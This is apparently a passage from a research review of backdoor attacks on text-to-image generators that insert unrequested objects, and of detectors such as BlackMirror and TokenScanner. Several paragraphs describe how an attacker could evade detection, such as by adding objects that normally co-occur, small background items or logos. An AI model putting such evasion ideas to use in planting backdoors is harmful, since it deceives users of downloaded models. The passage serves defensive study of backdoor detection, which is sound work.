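Of the attacks the team tested, BadT2I's corner patch is the closest to this. BlackMirror caught 96% of those pictures, and 100% with another patch, at false-alarm rates of 16% and 24% respectively. This shows that a detector can work even when no requested object is missing from the picture. But BlackMirror found the patches by checking whether part of the picture looked pasted in. A well-drawn gun on a shelf might not look pasted in, and the detector would then have to find it through the list of new objects.

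### Things nobody asked for

Clean pictures also often contain objects that the prompt didn't mention. In *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, Kasaei and Rohban (2025) point out that a model asked for a bowl of apples may add oranges, and one asked for a street with cars may add pedestrians. They argue that evaluations usually check whether the requested things are present and ignore whatever else the model drew. Their position paper includes no measurements, but BlackMirror's 93% false-alarm rate without its stability check suggests that such additions are very common.

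The stability check works if a clean model's additions appear in some variants and not others, but some additions are consistent. In another of Kasaei and Rohban's examples, a horse consistently appears with a rider. If the detector kept "horse" in all of its variants, the rider would look as stable as an attacker's object. If it deleted the word, the rider would probably disappear, so the result could depend on which words the detector happened to remove.

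An attacker could make detection harder by adding an object that normally goes with the requested one. A cup on a table is a new object if the prompt doesn't mention it, but clean models also draw cups on tables. A threshold low enough to catch a backdoor that adds the cup only some of the time would also flag many harmless cups. A gun beside a hedgehog would be easier to detect, because a clean model would almost never draw one there.

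Small additions may not reach the stability check. The vote that removes background clutter drops anything the vision-language model mentions in fewer than three of its five lists, and this could include a small object in the background. A logo might also get through, because the matching rule treats a typical example of a thing as the thing itself. A Starbucks cup would probably count as the requested cup.

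Evaluation methods also tend to treat additions as minor errors. *Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Scene-Graph based Question-Answering Agent* (2024) gives 3 points to a picture that lacks one or two requested objects and 6 to one that contains an unmentioned object, with more points meaning a better match. On this scale, a cat with a gun beside it would score higher than a cat of the wrong colour. The scale reflects the researchers' opinion of what matters in a picture, and they didn't design it to find attacks.

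In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied a related failure in eight image generators without backdoors. Their prompts mention something that shouldn't be in the scene, such as the tiger in "The coach is as fierce as a tiger." One model put a tiger on the team's emblem and banner, where it looked natural. For comparisons like this one, 25% to 40% of each generator's pictures contained an addition that fitted the scene. None of the evaluation methods they studied detected such additions, and CLIP-based scoring rewarded them.

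The comparison with backdoors is loose, because these prompts name the object and the team deliberately collected prompts that cause trouble. The study still shows that an unwanted object can fit a scene well enough to pass standard automatic checks. People also found the pictures hard to judge. Two annotators decided whether each object appeared and whether it disrupted the scene, and their answers had nothing in common for 588 of 2,841 pictures.

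Such prompts could also cause false alarms in BlackMirror. Its language model lists the nouns in the prompt, so it might list the tiger. The tiger would then count as a lost object in every variant, even if the picture of the coach were correct. The same could happen with the cars in "a street without cars". The team tested BlackMirror on plain descriptions of scenes, so its false-alarm rates are little guide to how it handles such prompts.

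A defender could make the check stricter by measuring how often an object appears when nothing in the prompt suggests it. Huang, Kim and colleagues similarly replace the object's name with a blank and count how often the model still draws it. To test for a backdoor, the defender would have to remove possible trigger words instead. A cup that disappears only when one meaningless token is removed would be much more suspicious than a cup that also appears when clean prompts ask for a table.

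### No direct test on added objects

BlackMirror appeared about two months before MultiAttack, so its tests could not have included that attack. BlackMirror chose its test attacks using the target types in *BackdoorDM*, which don't cover added objects. The MultiAttack paper leaves detection to future work, and the later tests by Li and colleagues don't include BlackMirror.

As of early October 2026, no published test appears to measure how well detectors that compare pictures with prompts find added objects. The nearest evidence comes from *BadVideo*, where a language model looked for unrequested content and flagged clean videos slightly more often than backdoored ones. That check examined each video by itself and didn't vary the prompt, so the result suggests a stability check is needed but gives little evidence of how well one would work.

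Results on older attacks may not carry over to newer ones. In *TokenScanner*, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested NaviT2I on seven kinds of attack that hide backdoors in LoRA add-ons. NaviT2I caught at least 90% of the backdoored LoRAs for five kinds but only 1.7% for one of the other two, even though the researchers gave it prompts that contained the trigger.

Liu and Zhang also point out that a detector like BlackMirror can find a backdoor only when it receives a triggered prompt. A user who tests a downloaded model with ordinary prompts gets ordinary pictures. Their own method runs every token in the text encoder's vocabulary through the model, without generating pictures, and measures how strongly the LoRA changes the response. Training on a trigger repeatedly pushes the weights toward that token, so the trigger tends to stand out.

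In a test on 840 backdoored LoRAs and 840 harmless ones, this method flagged 96.6% of the backdoored LoRAs and 11.0% of the harmless ones. The trigger was among the five tokens it ranked most suspicious in 99.4% of cases. The tests included no coexistence attacks. MultiAttack changes the model's original weights instead of adding a LoRA, so a defender would need a clean copy of the model to measure the change. But the method doesn't analyze pictures, so keeping the requested object in the scene would not by itself hide a backdoor from it.
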